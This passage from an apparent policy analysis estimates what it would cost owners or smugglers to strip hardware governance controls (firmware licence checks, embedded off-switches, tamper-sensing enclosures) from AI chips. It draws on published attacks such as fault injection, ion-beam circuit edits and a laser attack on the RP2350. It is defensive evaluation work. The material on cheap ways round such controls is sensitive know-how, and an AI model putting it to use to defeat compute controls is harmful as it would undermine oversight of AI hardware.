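- Class 1, "clever outsiders", may be very intelligent but have limited knowledge of the system and only moderately sophisticated equipment.
- Class 2, "knowledgeable insiders", have specialised training, potential access to most of the system and often advanced tools.
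- Class 3, "funded organisations", can assemble teams of specialists and pay for the best equipment.

These classes are based on the assumption that attackers with more knowledge also have more money and better equipment. Anderson considers them somewhat dated, because clever outsiders now rent the equipment of funded organisations, and university teams can do what once required a national laboratory. A points system scores skill and equipment separately, so it is better suited to rating an attack by a skilled student who rents a machine for an afternoon.

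### How certified devices have fared

The IBM 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4, the highest then available, and was designed to stop funded organisations. Its core sat inside a metal shield, surrounded by a membrane of conducting tracks set in a chemically similar material, which made the tracks hard for an attacker to find. Anderson and his students put considerable effort into attacking it between 2000 and 2005 but never found a way through the hardware.

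Most customers ran a banking program on the device, and Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond discovered that a programmer with access to the host computer could make it leak PINs or keys by sending it a series of permitted commands. The operating system was formally verified, meaning mathematical proofs supported its design, but the flaws were in the banking program's commands. Many came from the need to stay compatible with older equipment. Other high-end modules also failed through logical flaws. An AI chip could have the same problem if its licence check had to accept commands from older cluster software, and a stronger casing would not prevent it.

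In 1998 the researcher Paul Kocher announced an efficient way to recover keys from smart cards by measuring the chip's power consumption. According to Anderson, all the smart cards then on the market were highly vulnerable, and the discovery held up the industry's development for a couple of years. Manufacturers had known since the 1980s that such attacks were possible in theory, but efficient signal processing made them easy.

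This record suggests that certification against demanding physical requirements can produce hardware that resists skilled attackers for years. Certification is much weaker evidence that the commands the hardware accepts are secure, or that the hardware will resist a technique nobody has yet made practical.

### The limits of a certificate

A certificate applies to a *target of evaluation*, which is the part of the product that the developer submitted. CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), a presentation from the European standards bodies, warns that this target may be only part of the product. The developer of an AI chip might obtain a high rating for the security block alone, while an owner could still find a way to run useful work on parts of the chip that the block does not guard. The target would also normally exclude the regulator's signing key, since the regulator keeps it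 elsewhere.

Within the boundary, evaluators check for known attack methods. ENISA says its catalogue of these methods represents the current state of the art but is not exhaustive, and it encourages laboratories to look for new variants. Testing a new smart-card chip takes about three person-months. Evaluators can extrapolate from what they find, but the secret project in Petrie's threat model, with a budget of about $1 billion, could search for far longer.

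A certificate also becomes less reliable with age. Under the European Commission's rules, a product that has not changed may need to be reassessed because of new threats, and the certification body should withdraw the certificate if the product fails. Withdrawal alerts future buyers but does not change chips already sold. The Commission also gives fixing an exploitable flaw as an example of a major change that should lead to a new evaluation. A manufacturer that patches a licence check may therefore have to choose between waiting for the evaluators and shipping firmware that the certificate does not cover.

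Most experience with these methods comes from small devices. A typical smart card has a single die of up to 25 square millimetres, and its only outside connections are for power, reset, a clock and one serial port. An AI accelerator is many times larger and exchanges data at high speed with memory and other accelerators. Evaluators would have to examine far more ways around the control, or limit the evaluation to so small a part of the chip that the certificate would give little assurance about the whole.

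Casings trap heat, and they can also cause problems during shipping. A level 4 module must react to abnormal temperatures, and Anderson notes that aircraft holds can reach −40°C. He and his colleagues bought modules online that did not work when they arrived. An AI chip with the same kind of alarm could destroy itself on its way to an honest customer.

O'Gara and colleagues proposed in 2025 that auditors routinely check AI hardware against "FIPS-inspired standards" written for it. They suggested this as one of several starting points, including layered defences and formal verification of the most critical components, and did not define levels or tests. They also wrote that regulators would probably need strong evidence that a control was costly enough to circumvent. A FIPS-style list of features would supply only part of that evidence. A separate score for the effort of repeating an attack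 would add more, especially if evaluators also reported how many chips the attack ruined and how long each chip occupied a machine.

The Commission publishes a list of recommended protection profiles, which are sets of security requirements for particular types of product. The version it adopted in December 2025 covers passports, payment terminals, trusted execution environments and security modules for digital signing, among others, but has no profile specifically for AI accelerators. The closest match may be a 2023 profile for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip. A manufacturer might use it to certify a security module on an accelerator's die, but evaluators would have to establish separately that the accelerator cannot compute without the module.

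## Estimates worked out from a chip's design

Europe's certification scheme has no profile for AI accelerators, so anyone who wants to know what a built-in control would cost to remove has to start from its design. An analyst lists the components that prevent the owner from using the chip without restrictions. For each one, the analyst estimates what equipment an attacker would need, how long the work would take on each additional chip and how often it would ruin the chip. The cost also depends on whether the attacker can choose the weakest component or must defeat all of them. Three detailed proposals for AI chips differ most on this point.

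| Design | What the attacker must defeat on each chip | What could free every chip at once |
|---|---|---|
| Licence check in firmware | Any one of several checks | A flaw in signed firmware, or a stolen key |
| Embedded off-switch | Thousands of security blocks | A flaw the blocks share, an unguarded route through the chip, or a stolen key |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | The enclosure, without setting off its response, and then the processor | A flaw in the processor's software, or a stolen key |

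### A licence check in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a licence check, which is the quickest of the three to deploy. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip accepts a licence if it names that chip, has a higher serial number than any licence used before and carries a valid signature from the regulator. The chip then counts down the cycles and stops when none are left.

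The chip must record which licences it has used, or the owner could load the same one every week. Ordinary flash memory is poorly suited to this because an owner can restore its earlier contents. Petrie prefers one-time fuses, links that the chip can change once and never reset, but he guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse and the chip works for three years, 100 fuses allow a new licence every 11 days. With ten fuses, each licence has to last almost four months, and a smuggled chip could keep running for that long after the regulator cut it off. Petrie's fallback is for the chip to issue a random number each time it starts, as in his 2025 design, so that it needs no lasting record.

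Petrie considers two security features essential: start-up checks that reject altered or outdated firmware, and memory that the owner cannot easily rewrite. He infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 has both. On that basis, he estimates that existing chips could receive the licence check within a year, while a version built into new hardware would take two to four years.

The drawback is that an attacker needs to defeat only one part of the design and would choose the cheapest: the start-up check, the record of used licences, the cycle counter or the function that stops the chip. Removing the controls therefore costs no more than defeating that part, and strengthening the others does not raise the cost. Petrie suggests countermeasures for most of these parts. For example, the chip could compare several counters and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagree. For the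 stopping function, he writes only that the defence depends on the implementation.

The start-up check may be the weakest part of a chip's governance controls when the owner has physical access to the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe voltage-based fault injection as the most common physical attack on this check. On a chip without specific protection, the attack can make altered firmware pass as genuine. It needs only equipment that ENISA classes as standard. A chip can make the attack harder by repeating important steps and comparing the results. Petrie and Aarne do not estimate how many attempts an AI accelerator would withstand, so their account identifies a cheap class of equipment but gives no removal cost.

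There is good reason not to count the security features on current chips as protection against an owner with a laboratory. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues that Ansari quotes, examined these features. The H100 has keys that Nvidia fuses into it at manufacture, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and it can issue signed reports about its own state. Nvidia designed these features for cloud companies whose customers share machines. The RAND researchers concluded that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack" and make circumvention only incrementally more expensive. A chip might keep its secret keys safe while its owner stops it from enforcing a licence. The RAND finding concerns what the features are for and does not estimate the cost of an attack.

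Supporters of firmware controls can accept this and expect less of the controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, treats them as an imperfect supplement to export rules, one that would reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work. That aim is reasonable if most smugglers lack the skill for a physical attack, but less so if one group finds a method and sells it to the others.

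### The embedded off-switch

Petrie's 2025 design builds the licence check into thousands of separate security blocks on the chip. Each block keeps its own usage allowance and generates its own 128-bit random number (a *nonce*), using a circuit that can be as small as 70 transistors. The block accepts only a licence signed for that nonce, and it checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer wires permanently into the circuit. Old licences therefore don't work, and the chip holds no secret key to steal. An attacker would have to alter the blocks, cause them to make errors, or find a weakness outside them.

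The blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows just under 40,000 transistors for each whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Petrie is not consistent about how many blocks an attacker would have to defeat. He writes in his introduction that the attacker must get round "every single security block", but later that disabling the majority would be enough. The answer depends on how well the chip works with some of its parts blocked. Petrie expects any broken part to make the whole computation faulty, which supports the stricter requirement. But manufacturers routinely sell processors with a few defective cores switched off, and an owner might be able to steer work around blocked areas in the same way. Petrie also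 varies the number of blocks per chip, assuming 10,000 in his area estimate and 1,000 in his estimate of how many nonces the authoriser would handle.

These differences matter because the protection comes from the number of edits the attacker must make. Suppose the attacker disables each block with one physical edit, and each edit leaves the rest of the chip intact with probability q. If the edits are independent, the chip survives n of them with probability qⁿ. Petrie gives no value for q, so the values in the table are illustrative.

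| Chance that one edit leaves the chip intact | Survives 1,000 edits | Survives 5,000 edits | Survives 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If each edit succeeds 99.9% of the time, an attacker who has to make 10,000 edits, one per block, would ruin about 22,000 chips for each one that worked. At $25,000 each, those chips would cost more than $550 million. Defeating only half of the blocks would take about 150 chips per success. If only one edit in 100,000 damaged the chip, the attacker would lose about one chip in ten when defeating all 10,000 blocks.

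Time is a second obstacle. If each edit takes an hour, 10,000 edits would take one machine 417 days of continuous work, more than a third of the chip's three-year working life. At $100 to $350 an hour for a suitable machine and its operator, a range drawn from the real attacks in the next section, those edits would cost $1.0 million to $3.5 million per chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips over three years would occupy about 3,800 machines, even if no chip were ruined. On these figures, Petrie's $1 billion project could not unlock nearly that many chips.

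The result is less certain with 1,000 blocks. If each edit takes an hour and has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, an unlocked chip would cost about $340,000 at the lower hourly rate, including the purchase and the ruined chips. This assumes the attacker discovers only at the end which chips still work. The $1 billion project can spend $100,000 per chip, so it would still fail. If automation cut each edit to ten minutes and raised the chance of leaving the chip intact to 99.99%, an unlocked chip would cost about $46,000, and the project could get its 10,000 chips for less than half its budget. The two cases differ only in the time per edit and the chance of leaving the chip intact, and nobody has measured either on an AI chip.

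Petrie expects the numbers to favour the defender, partly because the smallest features on the newest chips are finer than most common focused ion beams can resolve. He would place the security circuits beside the logic they guard, and would also give each block several copies of its allowance counter so that a single edit would not be enough to defeat it. If each block took two edits, 10,000 blocks would take 20,000, and at a 99.9% success rate per edit the chip's chance of survival would fall to about two in a billion.

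Fault injection needs a different estimate because a failed attempt usually leaves the chip intact, so the attacker can try again. But the attacker would have to succeed again on each block whenever its allowance ran out. If a licence lasted a day and the chip had 10,000 blocks, the attacker would have less than nine seconds for each. A disturbance on a shared power supply could affect many blocks at once, so Petrie proposes that the blocks run their checks at random times. He also proposes adding detectors that reset the allowance when they sense an attack.

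### Flaws that the blocks share

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each edit succeeds or fails independently of the others. In a real laboratory the edits probably wouldn't be independent, because the preparation of the chip and the adjustment of the machine affect all of them. Suppose half of the chips are well prepared and survive each edit with probability 99.999%, while the other half survive with probability 99.801%. The average is still 99.9%, but about 90% of the well-prepared chips, or 45% of all the chips, would survive 10,000 edits, compared with 0.005% in the table. An average success rate per edit is therefore poor evidence of how many chips would survive all the edits.

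The bigger difficulty is that some attacks involve no edits. If all the blocks share a logical error, ten thousand of them give no more protection than one against an attack that exploits it. If there is a 10% chance that somebody finds such an error during the chip's working life, adding blocks will not reduce that chance.

Mixing block designs, as Petrie suggests, would limit the damage from a design error. Suppose a chip's 10,000 blocks are split equally among four designs, and one design has an error that unlocks all of its blocks. The attacker must still edit the other 7,500, and if each edit has a 99.9% chance of success, the chip has only a 0.06% chance of surviving. Mixing designs helps much less if the chip can work with just over half of its blocks unlocked, because the attacker then needs only 2,501 edits and the chip's chance of surviving rises to 8%.

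Chips of the same type all have the same unguarded data paths, so an owner who finds one can give other owners software that uses it. Petrie's audit of the layout would prevent this only if the auditors recognised every useful path through a chip with 80 billion transistors. They would also have to repeat the audit whenever the manufacturer changed the layout.

An attacker with a stolen signing key can defeat the blocks without altering them. The key's security depends on buildings, staff and procedures outside the chip's design, so the redundancy calculation does not cover the risk of theft.

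Someone in the supply chain could also weaken the blocks before manufacture. If the attacker altered the master patterns from which the factory prints the chips, every chip would contain the change. Inspectors who took one apart would still find the change hard to recognise, because a back door might consist of a few transistors and they would need a trustworthy original for comparison.

Ansari also questions whether the blocks can be as small as Petrie assumes. He thinks the budget of 40,000 transistors is tight once designers add glitch detectors and protection against attackers who measure power use or electromagnetic emissions. He bases this on smart cards and payment terminals, where such protection takes up a noticeable area. His concern about measurement applies only partly to the main design, since a block that only checks signatures holds no secret to leak. It applies fully to the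 variants Petrie recommends in case somebody breaks public-key cryptography, because those store secret keys. Petrie gives the area of one protected encryption circuit as 20 square micrometres on a 40-nanometre process. That figure is probably an error, because that area would hold only about 30 logic gates and the smallest such circuits need thousands.

Larger blocks would weaken the design but not rule it out. If each block needed three times as many transistors, 10,000 of them would take up 1.5% of an H100, which a government might well accept. A manufacturer that insisted on a limit of 0.5% could fit about 3,300 blocks. If a chip had a 99.9% chance of surviving each edit, its chance of surviving all of them would then rise from 0.005% to 3.6%.

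Licensing also puts burdens on honest owners. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces for each round of licences. The operator of a data centre with no outside connection might worry that the same message could carry out secret data. A faulty block could stop a licensed chip from working, although manufacturers already test a chip's many other components for similar faults.

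### A guarantee processor in an enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls the second processor in the flexHEG proposals a *guarantee processor* and recommends an open-source design for it. The sealed enclosure surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. If its sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements about its work. Designers could also make the device blow many microscopic fuses so that the AI chip never works again.

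Permanent destruction of the chip, the optional part, matters most for removal cost, because the owner wants computing power, not keys. Only destruction makes a failed attempt cost the owner the price of the chip. Erasing the keys may keep the chip out of clusters that obey the rules, since in Petrie and Aarne's version the guarantee processors encrypt the traffic between chips and share keys only with approved partners. But the owner could perhaps connect a group of chips whose controls have been removed to each other.

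Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to destroy the chip. Capacitors could send a voltage surge through critical parts and could be added to existing designs without changing the main die. Fuses spread throughout the chip would be harder to avoid but would have to be part of the original design. The third option, a reactive material on the chip's surface, is more experimental.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, reported eight tests of a cruder method, in which small explosive charges were used on an older Nvidia accelerator, the P100. Four of the tests destroyed the chip, one dislodged it, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker called the method reliable when correctly arranged, but only one of the successful tests used the arrangement he recommended. No test included a sensor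 to detect tampering and set off the charge. Getting legal permission to ship and install such devices would be another obstacle.

Another kind of enclosure has tiny manufacturing variations, unique to each copy, which the device measures every time it starts to derive a secret key. Engineers call this a *physically unclonable function*, or PUF. Drilling into the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key. The enclosure doesn't need a battery to stay protected while the power is off.

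Losing the key disables the chip only if the chip cannot run without something the key decrypts. Petrie and Aarne suggest firmware, or the finely tuned settings that an accelerator needs. They also point out that an attacker would have to obtain an unencrypted copy only once, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, to use it on every device. If a copy had already leaked, the enclosure would no longer keep the file secret, however expensive it was to breach.

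Even a sound enclosure protects only against attackers who need to open it. The guarantee processor receives data from the owner and runs software that its controllers can update, so it may contain flaws that an attacker can exploit from outside. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting an answer when any two agree. This would help against a back door in one of them, although they note that a compromised processor might also sabotage the chip's legitimate use.

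### What tests of enclosures have measured

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018) examines two commercial security modules with high official ratings. IBM's 4765 had a flexible wrapping under a hard opaque resin. The wrapping was printed with conducting tracks on four layers, at most 300 micrometres apart on the most sensitive one. HP's Atalla module had two rigid covers with tracks a millimetre wide, arranged in a single loop. It was certified at both level 3 and level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the earlier version of the American standard, so a module with a fairly coarse mesh could reach a high level. The only apparent difference between the two versions was that the level 4 one also erased its keys at abnormal temperatures.

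Both modules needed batteries, so Immler and colleagues built a cover that works without one. They made it from ordinary flexible circuit boards, which many suppliers can produce, and derived a key from the measured capacitance between the tracks. They collected statistics from 115 covers, carried out sample attacks and tested the covers under different environmental conditions. They aimed for security comparable to FIPS level 3.

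Immler and colleagues considered an attacker who makes holes at least 300 micrometres wide. They excluded attempts to remove the whole cover because they judged that this would severely damage it. They also argued that one 300-micrometre hole would be of little use, since a practical attack would need several or a single opening of three to six millimetres. Their results support the claim that a cheap, mass-produced mesh can detect drilling, but they did not set out to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to reach a working processor.

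A later paper, *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, 2022), studied a mesh that gives 256 capacitance measurements, from which the device derives 128 differences and then a key. Heat and electrical noise change the measurements slightly, so the device has to correct small errors or it would sometimes reject an undamaged cover. But drilling also changes the measurements, and if the device corrects too much, it removes the effect of an attack as well and keeps working. An AI accelerator's temperature varies far more than a typical security module's, so the right amount of correction would probably be harder to set.

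Radio sensing may suit large, hot equipment better. A transmitter and receiver inside the casing measure how radio waves travel through it, and an object that enters changes the pattern. Paul Staat and colleagues presented such a system for whole computers in 2022. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a panel that changes how it reflects the waves. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that tests of the prototype they cite had used only metal probes, which leaves its sensitivity to other materials unknown.

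They also counted four devices on the market with the highest FIPS rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of them, but the makers publish little about how the protection works. The lack of a public break is weak evidence of security, because a state that had found a method would have good reason to keep it secret. Petrie and Aarne expect that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, and they find the cost per device difficult to estimate. The flexHEG design therefore lacks the figure that a removal-cost test requires.

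### Heat, connections and repairs

The security modules in these tests are poor models for how an AI accelerator must be cooled. IBM's 4765 handled keys and short messages, and IBM specified it for surroundings between 10°C and 35°C. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the barrier also surrounds the cooling plate, it must let air or liquid through.

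For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest sending the air through metal foam, which leaves no straight path for a tool. A radio sensor could monitor the foam's exact shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside. Both ideas are plausible, but each adds a boundary that engineers would have to test against drilling, leaks and years of temperature changes.

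Fast connections are also difficult to secure, because data leaving the enclosure travels along cables that the owner can reach, so the guarantee processor has to encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne estimated the encryption work as a share of an H100's computing capacity, at about 75 operations per byte.

| Traffic to encrypt | Data rate | Share of computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the host computer and wider network | 128 gigabytes per second | 0.5% |
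| Direct links between chips | 900 gigabytes per second | 3% |
| Connection to the chip's own memory | 3,000 gigabytes per second | 11% |

Specialised encryption circuits might do the work more efficiently, and putting the memory inside the enclosure can avoid the largest of these costs. Petrie and Aarne think AI developers would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1–2%, or perhaps 5% if regulations required it. Encrypting the direct links could therefore use up most of the increase that regulated customers would accept, not counting the cost of the enclosure.

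Designers could avoid much of this by enclosing an entire rack, so that the fast links between its chips stay inside. A rack-sized enclosure would also be quicker to develop, because it wouldn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But it would be harder to maintain. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, a rack of 72 would have a 98% chance of at least one failure within a year. The operator would then have to open the enclosure, which the security design is meant to prevent, or leave the faulty chip in place and rely on spares installed from the start.

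Putting more chips in each enclosure also reduces the cost of removal per chip. Suppose each attempt to breach an enclosure costs $200,000, one attempt in five succeeds, and every failure destroys all the $25,000 chips inside. With one chip per enclosure, removal costs an average of $1.1 million per working chip, including $100,000 for ruined chips. With 72 chips per enclosure, the average falls to about $114,000, of which $100,000 is still for ruined chips. An attempt on a 72-chip rack might well cost more than $200,000, but it would have to cost 72 times as much to bring the average back to $1.1 million.

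Simpler, tamper-evident enclosures may be enough where inspectors have access. CNAS (2024) recommended tamper-evident chips as a relatively feasible next step, with stronger protection in later generations. Petrie and Aarne agree that a tamper-evident enclosure could be faster to build, because it probably needs no battery and no means of destroying the chip. They acknowledge that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. An owner who refuses inspections would pay only to open the enclosures and would lose no chips to a destructive response.

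The schedule is also a problem. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large data centres by 2027. They estimated that chip designers would need one to four years to include the necessary hardware in all leading accelerators, and that older chips would remain useful for advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If designers had started in April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne wrote, chips without the hardware would have stopped being useful for advanced AI work between about 2029 and 2033. It would be faster to add a guarantee processor to existing machines, for instance by replacing the component that connects them to the network. But an added part is easier to separate from the chip, and a smuggler could divert the chip before anybody installs the part.

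### From designs to working hardware

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, forecast that a concentrated research effort could demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still described both flexHEG and embedded off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Researchers have built some of the parts. For example, Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that monitors an accelerator through detailed measurements of its power use, but measuring a chip's work falls far short of preventing its owner from doing that work.

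In a student project, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) tested part of an off-switch in circuit code, the formal description from which engineers produce a chip. He added the switch to two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, where it accepted genuine commands and rejected repeated ones. He calculated that it would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area and take about 1,376 clock cycles to check a command. These results show that such a circuit can be small and fast, but they provide no evidence about physical attacks, since Forzani did not manufacture the chip. The design is also meant to resist software running on the GPU, whereas an owner could block the switch-off command or edit a single module instead of thousands.

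A design can also be open to an easier attack than its author considered. One of Petrie's additional security blocks uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence must include 50 of them, chosen at random. Petrie calculates that after five years an owner might have seen half the bits, and would then need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge a licence. With a one-second delay per guess, this would take about a year.

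That estimate assumes the owner keeps guessing the answer to one request. If the block issued a new request after every failure, some requests would happen to cover mostly bits the owner already knew. The average number of attempts would fall to about 1.8 million, or roughly six weeks at two seconds each. A longer delay or a larger secret would bring the time back up, and this block is only one of several types that Petrie would put on a chip. Still, a single change in the attacker's approach, requiring no new equipment or knowledge of the circuit, makes the estimate almost nine times too high.

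An estimate worked out from a chip's design therefore gives the cost of the cheapest attack its author thought of, and the true cost may be lower. Such estimates are most useful for comparing designs and finding the assumptions that most affect the result. For the embedded off-switch, those assumptions are the time per edit, the damage each edit causes and the number of blocks an owner must defeat. For the enclosure, they are the cost of a breach and the chance that the chip survives it. Measuring these values would require a skilled team to try to remove the control from manufactured chips. Until someone runs that test, the best available values come from attacks on other chips.

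## What attacks on real chips have cost

Jonathan H. of TamperSec said in an online discussion that changing the logic of a finished AI chip would probably cost less than $1,000. TamperSec develops protective enclosures for AI hardware, so it benefits if people believe that bare chips are easy to alter. The earlier calculations of removal cost also used $1,000 for each attempt.

### The price of one edit

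Jonathan H. assumed that a focused ion beam rents for $100 to $350 an hour, that one edit takes less than an hour, and that preparing a single chip takes about a day on other equipment.

The rental price is the best-supported part. Anderson's figure of about $100 an hour is close to it, and *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) mentions university machines that rent from $50, though it adds that using them takes a lot of training and expertise. The pump's chip had 250-nanometre features, which are very large by current standards, but connecting to its internal wiring would still be a challenge, according to the paper.

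Labour could push the total above $1,000. One university charged $165 an hour for staff to do the ion-beam work. At that rate, eight hours of preparation by a technician would cost $1,320, bringing the whole edit to between $1,420 and $1,670. Preparing many chips together would presumably cost less per chip.

Another participant objected that the paper Jonathan H. had cited for the preparation time described reading data from the memory of the RP2350, a small microcontroller, without editing any circuit. Jonathan H. accepted this but stood by his estimate, because laboratories use the same machine for both jobs.

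The participants also disagreed about whether ion beams can edit features as small as those on modern chips. The critic argued that the critical parts of a modern transistor are buried in a three-dimensional structure, and that an ion beam damages an area around its target that gets larger relative to the features as they shrink. Jonathan H. replied that gallium beams can make edits down to about 7 nanometres and helium beams down to 1 or 2. He put the smallest features of Nvidia's H100 at 9 to 12 nanometres. Both sides took some of these details from the chatbot Claude, so neither account is strong evidence.

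Jonathan H. also described the H100 as a 3-nanometre chip. According to Nvidia's documentation, TSMC makes it on a process called 4N, which belongs to the older 5-nanometre generation. These are brand names and don't measure feature size, but the older generation does have slightly larger features, so the correction helps his case a little.

His price estimate would be weaker for helium edits, however, because he put their cost at three to five times that of gallium edits, which implies $300 to $1,750 an hour. At the upper end, one hour on the machine would cost more than his estimated total.

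Besides having a narrow enough beam, the operator must find the right wire, cut it without damaging its neighbours, and leave a chip that still works. Jonathan H. would work from the back of the silicon, where few chips have wiring or protection in the way. He noted that manufacturers plan to move power wiring to the back, which could make this harder within two to six years. Working from the back also usually means thinning the silicon, and an accelerator sheds most of its heat through that side. An edited chip that starts up on a laboratory bench might therefore not survive years at full power.

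Even a large error in the price of an edit would affect the removal cost less than the share of chips that survive it. If each attempt cost $10,000 instead of $1,000, the removal cost in the earlier example would rise from $4,900 to $14,900 per chip. That is still far below the $106,000 per chip when only 20% survive. Neither side of the discussion gave a survival rate.

A billion-dollar project could afford to free 10,000 chips if one edit were enough to free each one. Ten machines running day and night could make 10,000 one-hour edits in six weeks. Preparing the chips one at a time would take 10,000 working days, or about 45 people for a year. If the design had thousands of security blocks, the machine time would rise in proportion to the number of blocks the attacker had to edit.

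Jonathan H. was mentoring a project to calculate more accurate figures for particular attacks. He called editing a chip's logic the most advanced invasive attack he could think of. He thought it would be simpler to read out the key a chip uses to identify itself, or to replace a separate security chip on the board. The price of editing the logic therefore matters only for a control that can't be defeated more cheaply.

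### The bounty on a small chip

The RP2350 provides better evidence because its maker, Raspberry Pi, invited people to attack it. The RP2350 Hacking Challenge offered a bounty for recovering a 128-bit secret from the chip's permanent memory, which was protected by secure boot and access locks. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) lists the published attacks. Some researchers disturbed the chip with voltage changes, electromagnetic pulses or a laser, and others imaged the memory directly. They attacked several parts of the chip's start-up process, so a cost estimate based on any one weakness would have missed the others.

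A successful bounty shows that someone was willing to find and hand over a method for the prize money plus any reputation or enjoyment they gained, but not what the work cost. An entrant whose employer already owns a laser bench pays only for time on it, and a hobbyist may charge nothing for months of evening work. If nobody claims a bounty, the attack may cost more than the prize, but suitable people may also not have tried, or someone may have found a better buyer.

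The prize is also a poor guide to the cost per chip, because the contest ends once an entrant has recovered the secret. An RP2350 costs about a dollar, so an entrant could ruin a thousand of them while searching for a method and lose only about $1,000. Ruining a thousand H100s would cost $25 million. A bounty on an AI accelerator would therefore need to include a supply of chips, or it would mainly test which entrants could afford to break them.

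Raspberry Pi then released a revised version, the RP2350A4, with a start-up program better protected against faults. Plin, an intern at the hardware-wallet company Ledger, used a laser to defeat a different part of this version. He used one chip, set up with the challenge's protections and a test secret of his own. The equipment cost about $250,000, close to the threshold between specialised and bespoke equipment on ENISA's scale. He also had to expose the back of the chip, which required destructive preparation.

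Most of Plin's work was finding where to aim the laser. He photographed the faint light that transistors emit when they switch, and compared images taken while the chip performed slightly different operations. He made five comparisons of about 11 hours each, roughly 55 hours in total. They let him limit one of his laser scans to about 0.006% of the chip's logic area, where he found two sensitive sites less than two micrometres apart. After this calibration, he could restore forbidden debugging access in as little as five seconds. He combined that access with a recovery mode to read the secret.

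An attacker would need to spend the 55 hours on imaging only once per chip design if the same sites worked on every copy, but Plin tested only one copy. The five seconds would apply to each chip and exclude opening and aligning it, which may take most of the time. Plin's access also lasted only until the processor fully restarted. That is long enough to steal a key, but an owner who used such a fault to bypass a licence check would have to repeat it after every restart.

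The chip stored its "debugging disabled" setting in eight copies, so that a few errors could not change it. But a single unprotected register could override the setting while the chip was running, and Plin attacked that register. He recommends adding redundancy to the circuit that enforces the setting as well. An AI chip could have the same flaw if it checked a licence in several places but sent the result through one wire.

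In his scans, laser pulses cleared bits across an area of about 53 by 25 micrometres but set the bits he wanted at only two sites. If other circuits behave the same way, a control is safer when zero means "blocked", as it does in Petrie's design, because a random disturbance is then more likely to block the chip than to unblock it. On other chips, though, clearing a bit could be harder than setting one.

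### What fault injection costs in general

Plin's equipment was at the expensive end. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed fault-injection methods and collected typical prices and success rates.

| Method | Equipment cost | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbing the clock or the power supply | $50 to $600 | 1.4% |
| Electromagnetic pulses | $4,000 to more than $10,000 | about 2% |
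| Laser | $500 to more than $50,000 | about 100% |

The survey's prices come from publicly available tools and its success rates from individual experiments, and all the figures are only estimates. It also reports that precisely timed clock disturbances succeed every time, and randomly timed ones in up to 75% of attempts. Equipment prices vary even more for attacks that use light or X-rays. Researchers first caused faults with light using a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer, while another team used a million-dollar X-ray beam to target a single transistor.

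A low success rate gives little protection if the attacker can try again quickly, so Liu and colleagues prefer to measure the average time to success. A method that works 1% of the time and allows ten attempts a minute takes ten minutes on average, while one that works 0.1% of the time but allows a thousand attempts a minute takes one minute.

For an expensive chip, the risk of damage matters more than either number. Suppose each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success and a 0.01% chance of destroying the chip. The attack would destroy fewer than one chip in a hundred before succeeding. At $25,000 per chip, those losses would add about $180 to the cost of each freed chip. If each attempt instead had a 1% chance of destroying the chip, the attack would destroy about 42% of the chips and add almost $18,000. The equipment might cost $600 in both cases. The survey gives no damage rates, so its prices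 are not enough to calculate the cost of removal.

Some of the survey's findings do apply to large processors. Neither high clock speeds nor multiple cores prevent fault injection. Forcing an attacker to cause several similar faults within a short time is a better defense, and Liu and colleagues say it makes the attack no longer viable. This only works if the faults really have to occur close together. Plin needed to change two bits, but the first change persisted, so he could work on them one after the other.

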